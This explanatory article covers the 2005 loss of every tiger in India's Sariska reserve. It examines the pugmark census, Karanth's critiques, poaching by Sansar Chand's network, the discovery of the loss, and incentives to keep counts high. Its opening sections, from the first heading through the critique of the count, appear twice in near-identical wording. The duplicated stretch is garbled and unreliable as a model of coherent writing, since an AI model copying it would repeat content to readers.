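# The Sariska tiger census failure of 2005

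## How did India count its tigers before 2005, and what was known to be wrong with the count?

Sariska is a tiger reserve in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Its official count stayed between 24 and 27 tigers from 1997 to 2003 while poachers were killing the reserve's tigers, and by early 2005 nobody could find a single one there. Reserve managers were accountable for the number of tigers, and their own staff did the counting. The case looks like an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less accurate once someone uses it to judge or control people.

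India's government began its tiger conservation programme, Project Tiger, in 1973. By 1993 the programme had selected 19 reserves for special protection, which state forest departments managed. Most of the country's tigers lived in ordinary forest outside these reserves. Vinod Rishi's *Monitoring Tigers in the Twenty-First Century India* lists the official totals, all based on footprints: 1,827 tigers in 1972, 4,334 in 1989 and 3,642 in 2001–02, including 1,576 inside tiger reserves in 2001–02.

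### How the pugmark census worked

Before the 1970s, India's tiger totals were educated guesses by hunters and naturalists, ranging from 2,000 to 4,000. Saroj Raj Choudhury, an Indian Forest Service officer, wanted a more reliable figure and devised a way to count tigers by telling their pugmarks, or footprints, apart. Down To Earth's *Imaginary tigers* dates the method to 1966. According to *Joining the Dots* (2005), the report of the five-member Tiger Task Force that the government set up after the Sariska loss, Choudhury proposed to find the prints of every tiger in an area and so count the whole population. The first national count, in April and May 1972, came to about 1,800 tigers. It left out Assam and the Sundarbans mangroves, both large tiger habitats, because the monsoon came early.

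The basic unit of the census was the beat, some 30 to 40 square kilometres of forest under one guard. *Tracking Tigers* (Singh 1999), a set of guidelines published by the conservation organisation WWF, set out what the guard and two helpers should do. Before the count, they were to choose the roads, stream beds and paths that tigers usually take. Where the ground was too hard or too leafy to hold a print, they were to lay impression pads, strips of finely sieved earth across the full width of the track. The count was to take at least seven consecutive days, preferably in the dry season. The team would search every route in the first three days, repeat the search in the same order over the next three, and use the seventh for rechecks.

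When census workers found a fresh trail, they measured the tiger's stride and picked the clearest print of the left hind foot. They used hind prints because a tiger walking at normal pace puts its hind feet down on its front prints, leaving only the hind prints whole. They used the left foot by convention. They traced the outline on a glass plate held just above the print, made a plaster cast, and then wiped out the print so that nobody would record it again.

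The tracings, casts and forms then went to an office, where more senior staff sorted them. They drew a box around each tracing and took the tiger to be male if the box was nearly square and female if it was clearly rectangular. To find duplicates, they compared the prints' length, breadth, stride, toe and pad spacing, and any scar or twist of the foot, along with where and when the team had found each print. If they still couldn't tell whether two similar prints came from the same tiger, Singh told them to assume they did. The tigers left after duplicates were removed became the count for the area, and a coordinator in each state combined the area counts.

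Singh described the result as an estimate of the minimum number of tigers, but the Task Force found that officials kept aiming for one exact figure.

### What the total depended on

Such a figure can be right only if the teams find at least one usable print from every tiger in the forest. Each tiger's print must also stay recognisable on different soils, and the officer at the desk must be able to tell it from other tigers' prints. The method also relies on resident tigers keeping to their own territories. If they do, two prints found in distant beats in the same week probably belong to two animals, and officers need to compare only prints from neighbouring beats.

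Tigers do not always keep to separate areas. Karanth (2003), in *Tiger ecology and conservation in the Indian subcontinent*, reviewed radio-collar studies. Females in Chitwan, in Nepal, held exclusive ranges, but those in Nagarahole, in southern India, seemed to overlap somewhat. A breeding male's range includes those of about three females on average. Young tigers without a territory wander across several ranges, and two such males in Nagarahole covered 77 and 99 square kilometres over six months. The larger area is the size of two or three beats, so several guards could record the same animal as it moved.

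The Task Force listed several errors in the count. Teams may miss some tigers' prints entirely. Officers may also mistake one tiger's varied prints for those of several animals, or two tigers' similar prints for those of one. The size of all these errors changes with terrain, season and tiger density. This variation is the most serious problem for detecting a decline. A method that missed a fifth of the tigers every year would still show a fall, but one that missed a fifth one year and a third the next would show a fall even if the number of tigers had not changed.

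An example from the Task Force shows that a small change in the total may not reveal whether a population grew or shrank. Suppose a reserve's count is within seven tigers of the true number, with 99 per cent probability, and the total goes from 32 one year to 29 the next. The true number was between 25 and 39 in the first year and between 22 and 36 in the second. The reported fall of three is therefore compatible with growth from 25 to 36 or a crash from 39 to 22.

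If the errors in the two years are independent and follow a bell curve, the margin on the *difference* between the counts is 7 × √2, or about ten tigers. Without other evidence, a reported fall of three would leave roughly a one-in-five chance that the population actually rose. A reserve with 25 tigers could lose eight, a third of its population, and two honest counts might still not show whether the number had changed. The ±7 is only an illustration, but the official totals included no margin of error.

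### The case against the count

The most persistent critic was K. Ullas Karanth, a tiger biologist from southern India, who published a review of the censuses in 1987. He argued, among other things, that the numbers had grown too fast. The national total more than doubled between 1972 and 1984, and the Bandipur reserve reported growth of 14 per cent a year for twelve years, although field studies in India and Nepal suggested that anything above 6 per cent was abnormal. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the national rate works out at just under 7 per cent a year, and part of that must come from habitats missing from the 1972 count. Singh (2000), in *Improved approach to tiger counting through pugmarks*, replied that tigers had responded well to strict protection and that such growth was possible.

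Karanth's check against food supply is harder to rebut. In Karanth (1993), *How Many Tigers?*, an article for the magazine of the Bombay Natural History Society, he estimated that a tiger needs about 3,000 kilograms of live prey a year and that predators usually take no more than a tenth of the prey present. Periyar reserve reported 175,000 kilograms of prey in 1983, which leaves 17,500 for predators. Its reported 41 tigers would have needed 123,000, seven times as much, without counting what leopards and wild dogs ate. Karanth accepted that staff might have undercounted the prey, but thought it more likely that they had overcounted the predators in several reserves. Most reserves failed the check, but Sariska's reported prey could have fed its reported predators, so the check would not have flagged its count.

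The fullest critique was *Science deficiency in conservation practice*, a 2003 paper by Karanth, Nichols and colleagues in *Animal Conservation*. They judged the census by the standards of animal sampling, where the two central problems are that nobody can search everywhere and that searchers miss animals even where they look. Let N be the true number of tigers, *a* the share of them living on ground that the teams search, and *p* the chance of detecting a tiger there. Leaving double counting aside, the expected count is *a* × *p* × N. The pugmark census in effect set both *a* and *p* to 1. If the real values were 0.5 and 0.6, a hundred tigers would yield a count of 30. If rain in the census week then cut *p* to 0.5, the count would drop to 25 even though no tigers had died.

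There was good evidence that in some places the census teams left much of a reserve unsearched, or missed many of the tigers where they did search. According to Down To Earth's account of the paper, the teams at Namdapha, in the far north-east, covered only about a tenth of the reserve in 1996 and made their impression pads from the wrong kind of soil. In Nagarahole, which has a high density of tigers, prints were often impossible to find on routes that radio collars and camera traps (automatic cameras triggered by passing animals) showed tigers used heavily.

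Karanth and colleagues ranked three possible aims of a monitoring programme from easiest to hardest: mapping where tigers live, tracking whether they are becoming more or less common, and estimating how many there are. India had skipped the first two and was failing at the third. I think this is the most useful part of the paper, because a reserve manager mostly needs to know whether tigers are disappearing, and a cheap index of tracks per kilometre walked, measured the same way every year, can help with that.

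## How did India count its tigers before 2005, and what was known to be wrong with the count?

Sariska is a tiger reserve in the Indian state of Rajasthan. Its official count stayed between 24 and 27 tigers from 1997 to 2003, while poachers were emptying the reserve. By early 2005 nobody could find a tiger there. Reserve managers were accountable for the number of tigers, and their own staff did the counting. The case looks like an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone uses it to judge or control people.

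India's government began Project Tiger, its tiger conservation programme, in 1973. The programme gave special protection to selected reserves, 19 of them by 1993, which were run by state forest departments. Most of the country's tigers lived outside the reserves, in ordinary forest. The official tiger counts were based on footprints. Vinod Rishi's *Monitoring Tigers in the Twenty-First Century India* gives the totals as 1,827 in 1972, 4,334 in 1989 and 3,642 in 2001–02, when 1,576 of the tigers counted were in tiger reserves.

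### How the pugmark census worked

Before the 1970s, India's tiger totals were educated guesses by hunters and naturalists. Saroj Raj Choudhury, an Indian Forest Service officer, devised a way to count tigers by telling their pugmarks, or footprints, apart. *Imaginary tigers*, in Down To Earth, dates the method to 1966. According to *Joining the Dots* (Tiger Task Force, 2005), the report of a five-member inquiry the government set up after the Sariska loss, Choudhury proposed to count all the tigers in an area by finding the prints of each one. The first national count followed in April and May 1972 and came to about 1,800 tigers. It left out Assam and the Sundarbans mangroves, both large tiger habitats, because the monsoon came early.

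The basic unit of the census was the beat, some 30 to 40 square kilometres of forest under one guard. *Tracking Tigers* (Singh, 1999), a set of guidelines published by the conservation organisation WWF, describes how the guard and two helpers should survey it. Before the count, they were to choose the roads, stream beds and paths that tigers usually take. Where the ground was too hard or too leafy to hold a print, they were to lay impression pads, strips of finely sieved earth across the full width of the track. The count was to take at least seven consecutive days, preferably in the dry season. The team would search every route in the first three days, repeat the search in the same order over the next three, and use the seventh for rechecks.

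When counters found a fresh trail, they measured the tiger's stride and picked the clearest print of the left hind foot. A tiger walking at normal pace puts its hind foot down on the print of the front foot, so only the hind print survives whole. Using the left foot rather than the right was a convention. They traced the outline on a glass plate held just above the print, made a plaster cast, then wiped the print out so that nobody would record it again.

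The tracings, casts and forms then went to an office, where more senior staff sorted them. They drew a box around each tracing and read a near-square as a male and a clear rectangle as a female. They compared the prints by length, breadth, stride, the spacing of toes and pad, any scar or twist of the foot, and where and when the team had found them. Then they removed duplicates. Singh told them to assume one tiger if they were still unsure whether two similar prints came from the same animal. The number left was the count for the area, and a coordinator in each state combined the area counts.

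Singh described the result as an estimate of the minimum number of tigers, but the Task Force found that officials kept aiming for one exact figure.

### What the total depended on

A count based on paw prints is accurate only if the teams find at least one usable print from every tiger in the forest, each tiger's print stays recognisable across different soils, and the officer comparing the prints can tell one tiger's from another's. The method also relies on tigers being territorial. If resident tigers keep to their own ground, two prints found in distant beats in the same week probably belong to different animals, so officers need to compare only prints from neighbouring beats.

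A single wandering tiger could turn up in the records of several guards, because it could cross more than one beat. Karanth (2003) reviewed radio-collar studies in *Tiger ecology and conservation in the Indian subcontinent*. Females in Chitwan, in Nepal, held exclusive ranges, but in Nagarahole, in southern India, there seemed to be some overlap. A breeding male's range takes in those of about three females on average. Young tigers without a territory wander across several ranges. Two such males in Nagarahole covered 77 and 99 square kilometres over six months, and the larger area is the size of two or three beats.

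According to the Task Force, teams may find no prints from some tigers. Officers may also count one tiger as several because its prints vary, or two tigers as one because their prints look alike. The size of all these errors changes with terrain, season and tiger density, which is the biggest problem for anyone trying to detect a decline. A method that missed a fifth of the tigers every year would still show a decline, but one that missed a fifth one year and a third the next would show a decline even if the number of tigers had not changed.

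A small change in the total may not show whether a tiger population grew or shrank. The Task Force gave the example of a reserve whose count is accurate to within seven tigers either way, with 99 per cent probability, and whose total falls from 32 one year to 29 the next. The true number is probably between 25 and 39 in the first year and between 22 and 36 in the second, so the population may have grown from 25 to 36 or crashed from 39 to 22.

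If the errors in the two years are independent and follow a bell curve, the margin on the difference between the counts is 7 × √2, or about ten tigers. With nothing else to go on, a reported fall of three leaves roughly a one-in-five chance that the population actually rose. A reserve with 25 tigers could lose eight of them, a third of the population, and two honest counts might still not show whether the population had changed. The ±7 is only an illustration, but the official totals came with no margin of error.

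### The case against the count

The most persistent critic was K. Ullas Karanth, an Indian tiger biologist, who published a review of the censuses in 1987. According to Rishi, one of his arguments was that the numbers had grown too fast. The national total more than doubled between 1972 and 1984, and the Bandipur reserve reported growth of 14 per cent a year for twelve years, whereas field studies in India and Nepal suggested that anything above 6 per cent was abnormal. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the national rate works out at just under 7 per cent a year, and part of that may come from habitats missing from the 1972 count. Singh (2000), in *Improved approach to tiger counting through pugmarks*, replied that tigers had responded well to strict protection and that such growth was possible.

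Karanth's check of tiger counts against the food supply is harder to rebut. In *How Many Tigers?* (1993), an article for the magazine of the Bombay Natural History Society, he estimated that a tiger needs about 3,000 kilograms of live prey a year and that large predators usually take no more than a tenth of the available prey. Periyar reserve reported 175,000 kilograms of prey in 1983, which leaves 17,500 for the predators. Its reported 41 tigers would have needed 123,000, about seven times as much, without counting what leopards and wild dogs ate. Karanth acknowledged that staff might have undercounted the prey, but thought an overcount of predators was the more likely explanation in several reserves. Most reserves failed the check. Sariska passed because its reported prey could have fed its reported predators, so the check would not have cast doubt on its tiger count.

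The broadest critique came from Karanth, Nichols and colleagues (2003), in *Science deficiency in conservation practice*. They judged the census by the standards of animal sampling, where the central problems are that teams cannot search everywhere and that they miss animals even where they do search. Let N be the true number of tigers, *a* the share of them living on ground that the teams search, and *p* the chance of detecting a tiger there. Ignoring double counting, the expected count is *a* × *p* × N. The pugmark census in effect set both *a* and *p* to 1. If the real values were 0.5 and 0.6, the expected count for 100 tigers would be 30. If rain in the census week then cut *p* to 0.5, the expected count would fall to 25 even if no tigers had died.

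Both values fell well short of 1 in some places. According to Down To Earth's account of the paper, the teams at Namdapha, in the far north-east, covered only about a tenth of the reserve in 1996, and the impression pads there were made of the wrong kind of soil. In Nagarahole, which has a high density of tigers, prints were often impossible to find on routes where radio collars and camera traps (cameras triggered by passing animals) showed heavy use by tigers.

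Karanth and colleagues ranked three possible aims of a monitoring programme from easiest to hardest: mapping where tigers live, tracking whether they are becoming more or less common, and estimating how many there are. India had skipped the two easier aims and was failing at the hardest. This is probably the most useful part of the paper for a reserve manager, who mostly needs to know whether tigers are disappearing. For that purpose, Newswise's *India's counts of tigers are wrong*, a press release on the study, recommended a cheap index of how often staff encounter tracks and other signs.

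Experts may not have been able to tell different tigers' prints apart at all. Bagla (2003) mentioned a controlled test that experts had failed, but gave no numbers. Karanth had run such a test at a zoo in the 1980s, and Rishi describes its design. Karanth gave 33 tracings, made from four captive tigers on two kinds of ground, to six wildlife managers with 4 to 12 years of census experience each. The most experienced declined to identify the tigers. The other five identified none of them correctly, and their counts ranged from 6 to 24. The managers did much better at telling left feet from right, front from hind and male from female, with 72 per cent of their answers correct.

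### The defence

Rishi objected that the zoo test was unfair. It mixed prints from two soils, although Choudhury had warned against comparing a print in sand with one in thin dust. It left out the stride and the location, which census officers use to remove duplicates, and nobody repeated it with other managers. The complaint about location is reasonable, since the test measured whether prints alone identify a tiger, and the full method uses more than prints. The complaint about soil is weaker, because guards in a forest take prints from whatever ground the tiger crossed.

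Experts did far better in another blind test. In *Evaluation of Pugmark Census Technique*, a thesis at the Wildlife Institute of India (WII), a government research institute, Sharma (2001) gave eight experts 15 prints from seven tigers. Six got everything right and two counted one tiger too many. Some people can evidently sort some sets of prints correctly, so Eric Dinerstein went too far when he claimed, in his foreword to Karanth and Nichols (2017), *Methods For Monitoring Tiger And Prey Populations*, that Karanth's experiment had put the idea of the expert eye to rest. But Sharma also tested 11 ecologists and 15 lay people, who sorted only about two-thirds of the prints correctly and overestimated the number of tigers. In both blind tests, the wrong totals were too high. One defender of the census, in India Environment Portal's *Catch a tiger by its pug*, had conceded that it might miss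 a tiger or two but insisted that counting one twice was impossible.

The best published support for identifying tigers by their footprints is *Identification of individual tigers (Panthera tigris) from their pugmarks* (Sharma, Jhala and Sawarkar, 2005), which used statistics instead of judging prints by eye. The researchers collected 23 sets of prints from 19 known tigers. They took 93 measurements of each print, plus three of the gait, and kept the 11 that varied little within one tiger's trail and a lot between tigers. Discriminant function analysis, a standard technique for sorting cases into groups, then assigned every set to the right tiger. In a mock census, they entered eight sets as if from unknown tigers, and the procedure correctly identified the four new tigers and matched the remaining two sets to tigers already on file.

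Their results supported using pugmarks to identify tigers but gave little support to the census. They needed about ten prints per trail, where the census guidelines asked for the single best one. They also needed dust between half a centimetre and one centimetre deep. When they traced one tigress on shallower and deeper soil, her prints mixed with those of other tigers, which was the problem Karanth had been describing. They ruled the method out for rainforest, floodplain and mangrove. They thought a total count might be feasible only in very small reserves with a few tigers, and recommended that managers elsewhere use the prints to estimate how many animals they had missed.

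Two WII scientists made a similar argument when Down To Earth asked them about the method after Sariska. A. J. T. Johnsingh, who co-wrote the 2003 critique with eight others, saw nothing wrong with using pugmarks as an indicator of the tiger population, but blamed the government for overusing them to get exact numbers. Qamar Qureshi considered the method quite reliable where the ground was good and tigers were few, but thought it failed where the ground was bad and there were many tigers. By that standard, Sariska ought to have been one of the easier places to count, since it was in the dry west and had an official count of some two dozen tigers.

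The people in charge also knew of the doubts well before Sariska lost its tigers. Karanth and Nichols (1998), in *Estimation of tiger densities in India using photographic captures and recaptures*, called total counts from tracks unreliable and offered a tested alternative. The environment minister, Suresh Prabhu, admitted weaknesses in the method in his foreword to Singh's guidelines. In the preface, M. K. Ranjitsinh went further, writing that nobody really believed the figures, including the people who did the counting, yet the number of tigers had become almost the only measure of a reserve officer's success. By mid-2002 the Project Tiger directorate was working on a replacement and conceded in a note that India still had no system for evaluating its conservation efforts. *Science deficiency in conservation practice* appeared in May 2003, and the Task Force dates the end of Sariska's tigers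 to 2004.

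## What happened to Sariska's tigers, and how was it discovered?

In March 2005, WII scientists compared Sariska's census totals with the number of tigers that forest staff had recorded seeing. The Tiger Task Force reprinted their chart, which runs from January 1997 to July 2004. The staff sightings appear to follow the order below, which fits the scientists' remark that sightings declined from 1999. The last column is calculated backwards from the kills that poachers later confessed to.

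| Year | Official census | Staff sightings | Tigers alive at start of year, from confessed kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 24 | 7 | |
| 1998 | 24 | 17 | |
| 1999 | 26 | 6 | |
| 2000 | 26 | 5 | |
| 2001 | 26 | 3 | |
| 2002 | 27 | 0 | 10 |
| 2003 | 26 | 1 | 7 |
| 2004 | 17 (reported as 16–18) | 0 (to July) | 4 |

Staff recorded 35 tiger sightings in the first four years and four in the next three and a half, while the census total barely changed until 2004. Chance can hardly explain a drop that large, but poor record-keeping might explain some of it. The Task Force found that staff had not kept the daily camp register properly, so a lack of recorded sightings could mean either that there were no tigers or that guards had stopped recording them.

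Tigers certainly lived in the reserve during some of the years when staff saw almost none. *Prey Selection by Tigers in Sariska Tiger Reserve* studied their diet from droppings between November 2002 and April 2003. Visitors were also still reporting tigers. Jay Mazoomdaar, the Indian Express reporter who broke the Sariska story, saw the logbook at the reserve gate, where visitors had to enter every sighting. He reported in *If Sariska Wasn't Enough* (2005) that it had nine entries for the peak season of December 2002 and January 2003, and 17 for the same two months a year later. Visitors then logged six or seven sightings a month until May 2004, and three in July.

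Those entries are hard to reconcile with one staff sighting in all of 2003. The two records may cover different people, but it is odd that visitors' sightings nearly doubled as the population collapsed. Neither record is good enough to show how many tigers there were.

The official totals were also inconsistent. The WII chart shows 26 tigers for 2001 and 27 for 2002. In a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, the environment ministry reported 22 tigers in Sariska for the 2001–02 national census (*CBI Inquiry on Status of Tigers*, 2005).

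### How poachers emptied the reserve

Local people had long poached in Sariska for small returns. The Task Force traced the change in poaching to 2001, when poachers linked to Sansar Chand, a notorious dealer in animal skins, killed two leopards there. The reserve's managers never fully investigated the case. Chand's network paid large sums in advance, and a single tiger was reportedly worth about $50,000, according to Dawn's *Tiger future not bright in India* (2005).

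Arrested poachers told interrogators they had killed ten tigers: three in 2002, three in 2003 and the last four in 2004. Mazoomdaar reported in March 2005 that the gang had shot one tiger over a buffalo bait and caught the others in metal traps. His sources said the men had hunted too often to remember every occasion.

Poachers sometimes operated openly. Villagers saw metal traps on the main tiger trails, and guards who confronted poachers were sometimes held at gunpoint. At Umri, a village in the reserve's core, residents told Mazoomdaar that armed outsiders came regularly and warned them to keep quiet. Other villagers helped the poachers kill and skin the tigers, according to the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigating agency. Villagers had little reason to protect tigers, because the authorities denied the 11 villages in the core roads, schools and even wells,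 and the government made no provision to compensate people for livestock that tigers killed inside the protected area.

Lack of money does not explain the loss. Since its creation, Sariska had received about two and a half times as much per square kilometre as the average tiger reserve. It had 305 staff, but their average age was 45 to 50 and the reserve had recruited nobody since 1987. Management was at its weakest in the monsoon of 2004, when rain made the hills hard to patrol. The deputy director left in June and his successor did not arrive until September. The field director was on home leave, so an assistant was running the reserve.

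### How many tigers were left

The confessed kills allow a rough estimate of how many tigers were alive each year, assuming that none remained at the end of 2004 and ignoring births and deaths from other causes. By this estimate, there were four tigers at the start of 2004, seven at the start of 2003 and ten at the start of 2002. The official counts for those years were 16–18, 26 and 27.

The number of tigers killed in 2004 is uncertain. The CBI concluded that poachers killed the last six tigers in the summer and monsoon of that year, and Mazoomdaar's sources in the ministry said five were killed in the monsoon alone. If six is right and the figures for earlier kills are correct, the reconstructed figures become 6, 9 and 12.

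Births and other deaths would change these figures too. Migration would hardly matter, because Sariska has almost no forest around it. The WII's data showed no cubs born since 2002, so births were probably few. Unrecorded deaths are more uncertain, because other gangs may have escaped arrest and the captured men had forgotten some of their hunts. Ten tigers is therefore closer to a minimum for the start of 2002 than to a best estimate.

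If the official figure of 27 was right, though, another 17 tigers must have died unrecorded within three years. This is possible, because poachers removed carcasses, but other evidence suggests a smaller population. The WII estimated from the available prey that the 274 square kilometres it treated as the core could support only 15 tigers. A guard told Down To Earth in February 2005 that there had been around ten the year before. The Task Force thought that six to ten tigers may have been left when managers were reporting 16–18. This range fits the CBI's six better than the poachers' four, but it only weakly confirms either figure because the Task Force had drawn on the same interrogations.

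Confessions made in custody can also be unreliable. In Down To Earth's *After tigers* (2005), one suspect's wife alleged that forest guards and officials had beaten him and their son while arresting them that April. This does not directly discredit the confession to ten kills, which had come out weeks earlier and concerned a gang already in custody. Mazoomdaar's sources also said that investigators had documents supporting the confession.

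The poachers' confessions do not explain why staff sightings fell from 17 in 1998 to three in 2001, before the first tiger kill they described. Either tigers were already disappearing for reasons that nobody established, or the staff had begun to neglect their records. The census counts may also have been too high from the start of the series.

Taking the census at face value also exaggerates the final wave of poaching. In the Lok Sabha's *Death of Tigers in Sariska* (2010), a member of parliament asked about the death of 28 tigers in 2005. On the available evidence, poachers killed about ten or twelve over three years, nearly all of them before 2005.

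### The last census

The last census of Sariska's tigers, in May 2004, gave a total that had already dropped to 16–18, so the common short version of the story, in which officials counted two dozen tigers in an empty forest, is probably wrong. Members of the Task Force heard informally that the team had really counted 12–14. The field director asked the state's chief wildlife warden for permission to count again, but no recount took place.

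A few tigers were probably still alive that May. Visitors were recording six or seven sightings a month in the logbook, and poachers confessed to killing tigers during the monsoon, which begins in June. B. M. Sharma, the assistant field director, told Mazoomdaar that he had seen no tiger since June, which suggests that he had seen them until then. The WII's chart shows no staff sightings from January to July, but it is the least reliable of these records because the registers were neglected.

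WII scientists checked the plaster casts from the census and found errors in the estimate, but the Task Force did not report how many tigers the casts really represented. One guard told Down To Earth that guards made new impressions from old ones to please their seniors, so the casts themselves may be unreliable. If between four and ten tigers were alive, the census overstated their number by a factor of 1.6 to 4.5.

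### How the loss came out

In September 2004 a group of WII students trekked through Sariska as part of their training and saw no tigers. They told A. J. T. Johnsingh, a dean at the institute. That November a WII researcher said his field team had found no evidence of tigers for four months, according to a second-hand account in *Sariska disclosure*.

Mazoomdaar, a regular visitor to the reserve, had his own suspicions by then. A local man told him the guards no longer found even pugmarks. Officials in Jaipur, the state capital, laughed off his questions, and P. K. Sen of WWF-India asked how he would prove there were no tigers. Mazoomdaar invited some of the reserve's staff to a deserted hotel bar, bought them drinks and told them an invented story that they could refute only by fetching the logbook. They fetched it, and while they argued, his photographer took pictures of the pages.

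The Indian Express published the story on the weekend of 22–23 January 2005. No official had seen a tiger or a pugmark for six months, although in a normal peak season pugmarks turned up about once a day. Arun Sen, Rajasthan's chief wildlife warden, replied that not seeing tigers did not mean there were none, and proposed waiting for the next census.

The environment ministry was less patient and ordered a two-week search for tigers, snares and traps after Sen and Rajesh Gopal, the director of Project Tiger, had inspected the reserve together. *Centre orders intensive search for tigers in Sariska reserve* (2005) reports that the ministry accepted a sighting by tourists on 28 November 2004 as the last. The last sighting Mazoomdaar had found was reported by two visitors from London on 11 November, and even the guards discounted it. If either report was right, at least one tiger survived the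 monsoon.

About 300 people searched Sariska from 1 to 15 February, roughly one person for every three square kilometres. They collected 11 samples of droppings, nine of which came from leopards, as Devraj reported in *Big Cats Fast Disappearing From Tiger Sanctuaries* (2005). Ranjit Talwar of WWF-India would not guess the age of the other two, because rain might have made old droppings look fresh. He gave more weight to the absence of any pugmarks or scratch marks on trees.

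Talwar led a separate survey on 11 and 12 February at the state government's invitation. His team found no direct or indirect sign of tigers and concluded that at most one or two could remain. The forest staff were reluctant to explain the loss but agreed that it had happened between July and December 2004. The team thought poaching was probably the main cause and could not rule out that junior staff had colluded with the poachers.

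The census was taken while Sariska still had tigers, but officials went on insisting that some remained after they were all gone. When The Indian Express (2005) published the WWF-India findings on 13 February, Gopal said that there were still tigers in the area and that tourists might have driven them away. Sen told Down To Earth that the search had found evidence of tigers. According to Frontline's *Missing tigers* (2005), the state government admitted that month that very few were left, but its forest minister was still hopeful in late February, largely because villagers had heard birds and monkeys make the alarm calls that signal a tiger nearby. According to the Taipei Times article *Tigers go missing at Indian nature reserve* (2005), park officials were still saying at the end of March that nobody could be certain before the May census.

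By then the WII had confirmed in an interim report that Sariska had no tigers. Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had ordered the CBI to investigate, and its preliminary report, which the ministry summarised for parliament on 2 May, also found no evidence of tigers. It attributed the local extinction primarily to poaching. At least two or three organised networks had been killing tigers and leopards in Sariska since July 2002. The investigators added that the park authorities had failed to track the shrinking population because they had no scientific monitoring programme. The government still takes this view. The National Tiger Conservation Authority's *Reintroduction & Population Recovery of Tigers in India* (2026) calls the crisis a monitoring failure.

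On 17 March, the National Board for Wildlife, which the prime minister chaired, recommended a review of the country's tiger reserves, according to the Lok Sabha's *Task Force on Sariska Tiger Reserves* (2005). That recommendation led to an inquiry by the Task Force, which visited Sariska in July and reported in August.

### What happened to the people involved

The Rajasthan government suspended seven of the reserve's staff: a range officer, two foresters and four unqualified guards. It chose them because they were responsible for the beats where an arrested poacher had pointed out that he had killed tigers. Other poachers then identified other places, but the Task Force found that the state had taken no action against the staff responsible there. The state also suspended the chief wildlife warden but never filed a charge-sheet against him, so under the rules he got his job back.

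The CBI had recommended transferring staff who had been at Sariska too long or whom it suspected of having vested interests. In June 2008 Mazoomdaar reported that some of the staff responsible had left, but many had only moved to other posts in the area and still worked at the reserve. In the Lok Sabha's *CBI Report on Sariska* (2005), the ministry said the inquiry would cover possible collusion by forest staff. In 2010, after the CBI had submitted its report, the ministry repeated the finding on poaching in an answer to parliament but did not say whether staff had colluded.

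Official auditors also faulted the Rajasthan government for failing to control poaching, grazing and tourist traffic in Sariska and the nearby Ranthambhore reserve, as Oneindia reported in *CAG raps Rajasthan for Tiger project failure* (2007).

The courts convicted some of the poachers. A special CBI court in Jaipur held Kalya Bawaria responsible for a series of tiger and leopard killings in Sariska and sentenced him to two years and five months in prison, according to the Asian Age's *CBI convicts poacher for Sariska killings* (2008). The CBI had linked him to middlemen who sold skins to Sansar Chand.

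Delhi police caught Chand in mid-2005 using testimony from poachers arrested over Sariska. Investigators held him responsible for at least ten of the reserve's tigers but struggled to prove it. In June 2008 a Delhi court discharged him in two wildlife cases for lack of evidence, as Shankar reported in *Sansar Chand Acquitted Again* (2008). India's Supreme Court, however, upheld a conviction against him. His record goes back to a 1974 arrest over 680 skins, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Down To Earth reported that another court freed him after eight years in jail because prosecutors had relied on an invalid supplementary complaint.

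In August 2006 a member of parliament asked whether the government had acted against anyone for filing false tiger data and using the money that went with it. The minister replied that independent experts had assessed the reserves on 45 parameters, but he did not mention action against anyone (Lok Sabha, *Number of Tiger Reserves*, 2006).

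## Why did the official number stay high, and is this an example of Goodhart's law?

In the late 1980s Sariska's official count was 40-odd tigers, until its director corrected it to 18–22. According to the Task Force, this caused a furore, and for more than a decade afterwards the management kept the official figure at about 24 or 25.

Rajesh Gopal, the director of Project Tiger, described the same pressure in 2005, when Down To Earth asked him whether any manager wanted to report the right numbers. He said that if one field director had reported 22 tigers, the next could not report fewer, because a lower number meant more hassle. Gopal had some reason to blame the reserve managers, who worked for the states and not for him, but this was still a surprising admission from the head of the programme.

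An inflated count becomes harder to correct over time. A new director might take over a reserve that officially has 25 tigers but actually has 15. He can report 15 and answer for ten missing tigers, some of which may never have existed, or he can report 25 and leave the problem to his successor. If the population keeps falling while the official count stays the same, the gap grows, and whoever reports the true figure has to explain all of it.

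The Task Force reasoned that managers judged by a supposedly exact number of tigers would manipulate the data to show continual growth. Sariska's totals hardly grew, so Gopal's explanation fits them better. The managers seem to have been trying to avoid a fall in the count.

In a 1993 editorial in the Bombay Natural History Society's magazine, J. C. Daniel wrote that junior forest officials too lazy to go into the field were making up census data. He mostly blamed pressure from governments, which he said could not accept any population that failed to increase every year. In the same issue, Karanth suggested more gently that people may have expected managers to produce concrete evidence of Project Tiger's success.

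### The cut of 1994

Project Tiger's leaders did not always believe the numbers they received. Karanth and colleagues, in a 2003 paper quoted by Down To Earth, wrote that field managers reported an increase in 1994 despite mounting evidence of poaching and weaker protection. In response, the authorities arbitrarily cut 750 tigers from the national tally to give field officials a sense of crisis. There was good reason for alarm, because in 1993 undercover agents from the Indian branch of TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, had seized 475 kilograms of tiger bone and 13 pelts, according to India Environment Portal's *Last chance for the big cat* (1994).

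A table published by the Indian Wildlife Club gives 3,750 tigers for 1993, down from 4,334 in 1989. If 3,750 is the figure after the cut, the managers had originally reported about 4,500, which would match the increase that Karanth and colleagues described. The published count fell only outside the tiger reserves, from 3,007 to 2,384. Inside them it rose from 1,327 to 1,366, so the reserve managers, taken together, could still point to growth.

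The cut may have made the national total more realistic, but the figure of 750 wasn't based on any measurement of missing tigers. The method and the incentives also stayed the same, and by 2001–02 the total was rising again.

### Laxity or deceit?

R. S. Chundawat, an independent wildlife researcher and one of Karanth's co-authors in 2003, doubted that reserves inflated their numbers to get money. He told Down To Earth that funding was always available. He blamed officials who had little interest in fieldwork, and a census method that had a very high error rate and left a lot of room for fudging.

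He was probably right about the money. Down To Earth's *The Sariska scam* reported that many reserves returned central funds unspent every year because their states had not paid their share. A manager who could not spend his existing grant had little reason to invent tigers to get a bigger one. But this objection does not apply to Gopal's explanation, which was about avoiding trouble, and a manager could easily be both lazy and afraid of reporting a lower number.

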